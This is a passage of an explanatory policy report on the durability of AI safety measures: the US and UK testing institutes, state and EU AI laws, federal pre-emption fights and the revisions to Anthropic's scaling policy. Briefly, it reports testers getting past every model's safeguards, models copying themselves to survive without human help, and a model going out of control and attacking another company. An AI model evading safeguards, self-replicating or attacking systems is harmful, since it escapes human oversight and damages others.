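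Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the move strengthens CAISI or silences it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office declined in November 2026 to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### Why the British institute is larger

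CAISI had about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, as it had in each of the two previous years, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In November, ABC News still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons agree once the loan is counted, and they imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year.

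Part of the budget gap dates from 2023. Sunak's government wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and funded its taskforce before the taskforce had produced anything. The American institute started as a small unit in an agency that must ask Congress for money every year. A British government with a parliamentary majority can spend largely as its ministers choose, whereas an American president who wants a larger institute has to persuade Congress. The same freedom would let a British government hostile to the institute cut it quickly, so its larger budget doesn't prove that it is more secure.

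The British institute also has strong connections within government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Britain may have another reason to support the institute, because few of the companies that build the most advanced models are based there. Expert testers give Britain a say in those companies' decisions, and the tests inconvenience few British firms.

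Developers' reports give some idea of what the institutes' funding achieves. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because developers choose what to publish and CAISI may have given them findings from classified tests that nobody can publish. Still, UK AISI can point to specific flaws that a developer acknowledged, which is better evidence of usefulness than a count of completed evaluations.

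UK AISI continued to work on more than conventional security after it was renamed. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covered models' ability to copy themselves as well as their chemical, biological and hacking skills. The institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, although some newer safeguards took experts hours to defeat, compared with minutes for older ones.

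| Function | US institute before June 2025 | US centre since then | British institute before February 2025 | British institute since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; part of NIST | No statute; part of NIST, with growing White House control | No statute; part of the technology ministry | No statute; part of the technology ministry |
| Budget | $10m a year | $10m a year, plus about $5m from a loan in 2026 | £100m to start its predecessor | About $80–90m a year |
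| Staff | Small technical team under one director | Small technical team; two directors gone in 2026 | Technical team recruited partly from AI companies | More than three times CAISI's staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with more developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Some results of tests on American models | Mostly halted in June 2026; a report on a Chinese model in July | Research and some test results | Research, and findings in developers' reports |
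| Influence on decisions | Advice only | Advice only; on the edge of the main decisions of 2026 | Advice only | Advice only, with close links to the prime minister and security agencies |

### The international network also dropped "safety"

The two institutes used to test models together. They examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024 and published the results. In November 2024 they also helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

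The network survived the change of American president. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had led at first. A network of ten members can continue if one loses interest, much as the ozone treaty could survive a departure, but without full American participation it would lack the government with the most power over the leading developers.

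Cooperation between the two institutes is harder to judge. Their agreement to share research and test models is still in place, but Britain seems to have done more of the work, according to Transformer. CAISI's newer duties may also hinder cooperation. Its 2025 instructions include ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards", a phrase that *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) quotes as a sign of its changed mission. Foreign partners have less reason to accept CAISI's test methods as neutral if its job includes securing that dominance. That would weaken the coordination effect that Pierson counts as one source of durability.

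### Two bills to make CAISI permanent

Members of both parties have been trying to write the institute into law since before its first renaming. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one such bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, by voice vote in 2024. Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced a new version on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk reports that the new bill would write CAISI into law, require NIST to develop ways of testing AI systems by attacking and defending them, and require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. It would also exclude China from an international coalition on standards unless China met trade conditions.

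The House bill is Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to authorise that much, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules do not let a bill exceed a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

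Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million each year, because the authorization only permits the spending. If it appropriated the full amount for all six years, CAISI would receive $120 million, about as much as UK AISI spends in a year and a half.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. House Republicans still hoped to pass Obernolte's before January, when both bills lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

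Supporters want permanence for somewhat different reasons. Obernolte wants continuity between administrations, and he wants CAISI's evaluations to serve as a toolbox for the agencies that already regulate medicine, transport and other sectors. In July he also cited OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Cantwell stresses voluntary standards and American competitiveness. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Kratsios told Congress in January that CAISI should focus on standards, NIST's traditional strength. A permanent centre that did only this would test much less than Obernolte wants.

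They also share a practical reason, which is staffing. Kratsios told the House in July that CAISI needs money to attract experts for "tours of duty" because AI companies pay far more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Job security may also help attract them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, expects Obernolte's bill to let CAISI do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

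Critics reply that making CAISI permanent without giving it authority would preserve a weak body. Companies don't have to give it their models, and officials don't have to read its findings. A statute that only established the centre would have prevented none of its losses in 2026, since the White House could still have removed Burns, taken down the notice and stopped the reports. Congress could require the centre to publish its assessments, except for dangerous details. It could also protect the director from sudden dismissal, though presidents tend to resist such limits in court.

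A stronger body would be harder to create. The House bill probably passed committee unanimously because it places almost no burden on developers. David Sacks has warned that overzealous testing would slow companies down, whoever does it, and a CAISI that could delay a release would have determined opponents. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act takes a middle course. CAISI would license independent auditors, and the act would require leading developers to hire one but not to follow the auditor's advice. The draft's provisions on state law made it too contentious to pass this year.

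UK AISI also suggests that a testing body can matter without legal authority. Like CAISI, it has no power over developers, yet they give it their models and publish some of its findings. Its influence comes from good staff, money and attention from ministers, and Congress could give CAISI at least the staff and money without granting it new powers. But a company that disliked a British finding could stop cooperating, and only a law could prevent that. Kyle said in 2024 that he would make developers' testing promises legally binding and give the institute more independence, but no such law has passed.

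### Did the new name protect the work or mark its loss?

The case that the new name protected the institute's work is strongest for testing. The institute had lost its first director and the order behind it when Lutnick's department revived it. Within a year, it had agreements with more of the leading developers. A unit with "safety" in its name might have been an easy target for officials who associated the word with censorship. Safety advocates welcomed the change at the time. In a statement that MacKenzie published, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the focus on model evaluation as a sign that officials accepted that innovation and security "must go hand in hand".

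The institute may not have needed a new name to survive. In 2024, when it still had the old one, Republicans on the Senate committee and on a bipartisan House task force that Obernolte helped lead supported making it permanent. Developers wanted it to continue, and $10 million a year is too little to attract budget-cutters. Trump might have abolished it under the old name, but it had enough support that this was far from certain.

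The best evidence for the opposite view is in the institute's relations with the public. Oduro points out that the earlier institute aimed to work with academics and civil society groups, while CAISI's first duty is to industry. In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff presented five areas of focus in a NIST (2026) briefing. Two concerned secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The other three were spreading AI through the American economy, promoting its adoption abroad and tracking competition with China.

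But the public's role had begun to shrink under Biden. At NIST's first workshop for the institute in November 2023, one proposed working group was on society and technology. Oduro asked for all the groups to address civil society's concerns. NIST did not do that, and later turned the society group into one on safety and security. Some of the lost subjects have since come back. The institute's consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026, but its new task groups include one on risks and impacts and another on bias and limitations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST has published so little about the consortium's earlier work that outsiders cannot tell whether work on these subjects is being revived or the groups exist only in name.

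The timing is evidence against blaming the new name for CAISI's loss of influence and the end of its published reports. Officials removed Burns and stopped the reports about a year after the renaming, during a feud with Anthropic and a rush to respond to Mythos. They could have done the same if CAISI had still been called the AI Safety Institute. Britain's institute took a similar new name, kept its influence and continued to publish.

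The change of emphasis may still have made secrecy easier. Once officials describe AI testing mainly as a matter of national security, security agencies have a stronger claim to control it. Analysts cited by the Hindustan Times expected those agencies to share less with the public than CAISI had as a civilian body. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the same framing also pushes aside risks to privacy and civil rights. Britain's institute kept publishing with "security" in its name, so the emphasis did not make secrecy inevitable in Washington. American officials chose to stop most of the reports, and unless Congress requires publication, a later administration could restart or stop them again without changing a law.

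## AI safety laws under pressure to delay, replace or override them

CAISI had no statute to protect its work. Opponents of AI measures that are written into law have turned to legislatures, courts and the federal government. They have won delays and rewrites, but they have not yet removed a major AI law without a replacement.

### Colorado replaced its act before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination, not the weapons and cyberattacks that the testing institutes study. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. From 1 February 2026, developers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by these systems, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act but wanted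 lawmakers to amend it because he thought it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado lawmakers failed to agree on amendments to the act in 2025 and instead delayed its start date to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued, claiming that the act violated its rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department asked to join the case. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act while a judge considered xAI's request to block it. The resulting court order also covered any replacement that lawmakers passed in the same session, so rewriting the act would not automatically end the lawsuit.

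On 1 May, Colorado senators introduced a bill to replace the state's AI law. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the requirements lawmakers removed. Developers and the companies that use their systems no longer have a specific duty of care to avoid discrimination. The companies using the systems no longer need a risk-management programme or an assessment of each system's impact. Lawmakers also removed the duty to report to the attorney general.

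The new law still requires companies to tell people when an AI system materially influences an important decision about them. A company that turns someone down must explain the decision within 30 days. That person can correct false information about themselves and ask for a human to review the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable". These duties begin on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

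Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado under older laws, but the rewrite makes it harder to find because it shifts most of the responsibility for looking from companies to the people affected. A bank can discover that its lending system rejects one group unfairly by testing it on thousands of applications, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell from a letter explaining a single decision.

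The Trump administration made nearly the opposite choice for the federal government's own AI in April 2025, when it kept the testing requirement and dropped the notice requirement. Neither safeguard therefore seems naturally more durable than the other. Companies in Colorado objected to the cost of assessments, while federal agencies already had staff to carry them out.

The lawsuit probably affected the timing of Colorado's retreat more than its direction. Polis had doubts about the act from the day he signed it, and lawmakers had tried to amend it a year before xAI sued. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who sponsored both the original act and its replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and described himself as "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from another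 law firm, Goodwin, connects the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, including a European agreement to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. But negotiators reached that agreement in May 2026, too late to have started Colorado's rewrite.

### The European Union delayed some duties and enforced others

The European Union's AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. Companies were supposed to comply with most of the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

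European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, so supporters of the delay argued that companies risked paying for the wrong safeguards. But Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, sees a wider move in Brussels from safety towards "competitiveness", which it attributes to industry pressure, weak growth and fear of American retaliation. It notes that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels reportedly rose by more than 50% over four years, to $175 million in 2025. Both explanations can be true, since the unfinished standards gave politicians who already wanted a delay a respectable reason to support one.

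The delay will affect which systems must comply even after it ends. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company that starts selling a hiring system in 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the original timetable, for as long as it doesn't significantly change the system's design.

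The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on schedule. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent, which apply from 2 December 2026.

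European legislators therefore weakened and strengthened the same act within a few months. They postponed duties on thousands of ordinary businesses but kept those on a few large developers, most of them American. Chatham House also has doubts about the duties on large developers, and describes the code of practice that most of these developers have agreed to follow as non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The Commission's legal powers do not depend on the code, but it could choose not to use them if it feared a trade dispute with the United States.

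Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law. The government introduced it in June 2022, and it lapsed while still in committee, so opponents did not have to defeat it in a vote.

### State laws on the most capable models

Three American states have passed laws aimed at severe risks from the most capable models. The laws' sponsors made most of their concessions before the laws took effect.

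California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, after lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

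A developer can change its plan under SB 53 if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The safeguards could therefore become weaker even if the statute stays the same.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.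 It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul's changes removed the part of the act that could have stopped a release. A developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it may still release a dangerous model, and New York would then have to rely on other laws or public criticism.

Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier safety measure, SB 315, shortly before federal legislators released their own proposal in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal draft would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought these provisions drew on the laws of all three states. If so, the state laws have already had an effect that a later repeal in California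 or New York would not undo.

A bill is easier to stop before it becomes law. Utah's HB 286, written by Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state's Senate leader, a fellow Republican, in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the proposal back in 2027, so the White House's success may be temporary.

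### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption is the most serious legal threat to state AI laws because it can override many of them at once. Congress has considered it repeatedly since 2025 without enacting it, and the administration has tried to achieve part of the same effect without Congress.

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led a push for a ten-year moratorium that would have used federal money to press states not to enforce their AI laws. The House passed a version as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium offered almost nothing in return for the state protections it would have suspended, and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter version with Cruz but then abandoned it, fearing that it would still block laws protecting children and musicians. She proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium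 from the bill.

The 99–1 vote overstates how isolated Cruz was, because he voted for the amendment himself after the compromise collapsed. By September he was calling the idea "not at all dead", according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new language in November. An attempt to attach pre-emption to that year's defence bill also failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

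Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and it directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

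A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but Congress has to pass that law or authorize an agency to make it. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that "an executive order can't block states" and promised to keep regulating AI. The task force can only ask judges to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. By late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force's work would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

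The order may still have discouraged some states. A legislature that expects a lawsuit and a loss of broadband money has a reason to pass a weaker law, and Colorado passed a weaker law while the Justice Department was trying to join the case against the state. This pressure is hard to measure because it produces no court rulings and is hard to separate from the objections that local businesses and governors would have raised anyway.

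In 2026 Minnesota banned services that let users "nudify" a picture of a real person, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company. The department argued that the ban covered lawful conduct and went further than federal law, according to The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right*. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports.

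But the judge did not settle whether the ban violates free speech. He relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. A company that sued promptly over a law restricting its model's output could do better. California's SB 53 may be safer from such challenges because it regulates safety plans and incident reports rather than chatbots' answers, though companies can also object on free-speech grounds to being forced to publish information.

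The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement based on another legal theory. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied pre-emption means that a state law gives way to a conflicting federal law even though Congress never wrote that it should. Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks before the vote. EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to override state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and even a final version would be the agency's opinion of the law, which judges could reject.

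### What Congress offered the states in return

Blackburn had killed the moratorium, but in March 2026 she proposed her own federal override, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that her bill combined pre-emption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. At about the same time, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", while leaving states free to enforce general consumer and child-protection laws and to control their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

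Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would have stopped states from specifically regulating how developers build AI models for three years, while leaving them free to regulate how people use those models. In exchange, it would have placed binding federal duties on the largest developers, including risk plans covering any foreseeable risk that a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack. Penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

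The federal safety duties and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. A deadlock in Congress would therefore have restored the states' powers but ended the federal duties. California could probably have resumed enforcing SB 53 if it had not repealed the law in the meantime. A state that had put off legislating would have had to start again.

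Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Unions and consumer groups objected at once. The Democrats leading a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge laws it was not meant to cover.

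Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its pre-emption would make it harmful overall unless Congress changed it. He wanted Congress to keep the safety duties and narrow the pre-emption, whereas some opponents rejected the exchange of pre-emption for safety duties altogether. Critics often combined these two complaints.

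Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills. The bills sent to the House science committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The main safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Its original bar on new state obligations was more limited than the draft's freeze. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its "narrower preemption".

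The FRONTIER Act would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the restriction, and then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). No other federal official could restrict a model for the same reason. The government would therefore gain a clear power to stop a dangerous model but lose some of the freedom it used against Anthropic's models in June.

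After the elections, Trahan went further and proposed a floor for state laws. Her revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December and that Trahan may advance the bill without him.

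A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would leave courts to decide whether a state's rules were in fact stricter. For example, federal law might require an outside audit every six months, while a state required one every year but gave auditors more access. A developer could then dispute the state's claim that its law was stricter. Congress could reduce these disputes by requiring each duty to be compared separately or by naming someone to decide.

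Supporters of pre-emption have had to offer more each time. They first proposed suspending state laws for ten years and offered little in return. They then offered federal duties in exchange for a three-year freeze, and may now have to accept a federal minimum that states can exceed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan as saying that AI policy would be "built to last if it’s written by both parties". If Trahan goes ahead alone, her bill may protect the states better but be less likely to survive a change of majority.

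### One national rule or many

One argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, including people who had no vote there. Matt Schruers of CCIA says that conflicting definitions and duties cost small companies most and could lead some of them to leave a state. He denies wanting pre-emption "for its own sake" and says what matters is whether the country has a "harmonized national approach". Another argument is national security, since state officials cannot see classified tests or negotiate with China.

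Defenders of state authority answer that Congress has not produced a national rule to replace the state ones. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", where lawmakers can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the panel in Keith's report that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. In his article a year earlier, he wrote that there was "no evidence" that AI companies could not comply with existing laws.

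The two sides could reasonably divide the work. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia takes a similar view, as did the June draft. But there is no federal frontier safety law yet, so if states left catastrophic risks to Congress now, no statute would cover them.

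Repealing several state laws is also harder than repealing one federal law. If three states each had a 20% chance of repealing their frontier law in the next few years, and decided independently, the chance that all three would repeal is 0.8%. The country would be more than ten times as likely to end up with no frontier law if it relied on a single federal law with a 10% chance of repeal. Because developers usually sell the same model nationwide, even one remaining state law would preserve much of the protection. But a federal override could remove all three state laws together, so the fight over pre-emption matters more for their survival than politics in any one state.

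### The November 2026 elections

The November 2026 elections made a broad override much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships, giving them 30, and took full control of six more state governments. New Democratic attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas may be more willing than their predecessors to defend AI laws in court.

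The incoming majorities have said more about investigations than about legislation. Senator Ed Markey predicted enough subpoenas to require "new forests". Democratic leaders plan to examine the administration's chip exports and Nvidia, and members want to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, said in October that he might create a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the panel to protect their jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a joint committee on AI.

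Democrats can now block a bill they dislike but cannot easily pass one. They need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Trump's task force can continue in the meantime, because an executive order does not need Congress's support.

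Public opinion gives some Republicans a reason to cooperate. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center earlier in 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to inform Congress when AI systems malfunction. But general support for regulation does not show which duties legislators should impose, and voters may care more about data centres near their homes than about safety plans for new models.

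Democratic control does not guarantee stronger laws either. Among Democratic governors, Newsom vetoed, Hochul weakened and Polis replaced the strongest AI bills their legislatures had passed. Polis also supported the moratorium on state laws. All three want to keep technology companies investing in their states, and a new Democratic governor in another state may feel the same pressure.

### How the laws have fared so far

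None of the five main statutes has disappeared without a replacement.

| Law | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | Delayed, then repealed and replaced by a narrower law before it took effect |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties delayed; rules for general-purpose models in force; new bans added |
| California's SB 53 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Narrowed as a condition of signature; takes effect in January 2027 |
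| Illinois's SB 315 | Stands |

Of the five laws, legislators have replaced one, delayed duties in two and narrowed two. All three happened to Colorado's law. Federal officials have pre-empted none of the five. Five prominent laws are too few to show reliably how often AI safety laws are reversed, especially since most are less than two years old.

A revoked order can still do more good than a statute that lawmakers replace before it takes effect. Companies reported to the government while Biden's order was in force, whereas Colorado's act was law for two years but never bound anyone.

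Lawmakers have delayed or removed only duties that had not yet taken effect. California's law and Europe's rules for general-purpose models were already in effect and remain intact. One explanation is that companies fight hardest before they have paid to comply, and a long wait gives them time to win. Another is that the delayed duties were more expensive and applied to more businesses. Lawmakers often give companies longer to prepare for expensive duties, so it is hard to tell whether the wait or the cost made these duties vulnerable. Starting duties sooner would help only if the wait was the problem.

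## Company safety pledges that were rewritten

A company can weaken its own safety pledge without approval from a legislature or a court. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since September 2023. In the most important revision, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

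The first RSP (Anthropic, 2023) set out a series of "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company put Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. The company could release the model only if expert testers tried and failed to get its help with a catastrophic attack.

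If Anthropic could not meet these requirements in time, it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it (a measure that also counts better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to show warning signs at about one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. A model that showed no warning signs at one test should therefore still be below the danger point at the next. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

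Anthropic left itself almost no room to use rivals as an excuse for loosening its pledge. It excluded other companies' language models when it measured the risk from its own, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom". It could imagine a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

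Amending the RSP was much easier. The board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, but the procedure also allowed large ones.

### An exception for competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, write that the same version introduced a much broader exception.

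Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

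An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards could now trigger the exception, which in 2023 had required something like a rogue state. In the main text, Anthropic still promised that if it could not give a model level-3 security, it would pause training of equally or more capable models until it could. Someone who read only the main text would have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

Anthropic also loosened other parts of the RSP. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold safety margin with a more general requirement, and it stopped treating early signs of self-copying as a reason for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that level-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

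The company gave a technical reason for each change, and some are convincing. For example, it argued that terrorists were more likely to get help with a biological weapon by bypassing a public model's safeguards than by having an employee steal the weights. But it made the last two changes in the roughly two months before it first applied level 3, later in May 2025. This timing shows that a company that writes its own requirements can narrow them just before it has to meet them.

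The RSP did lead to stronger safeguards. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public requirement gave them a reason to cooperate.

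### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

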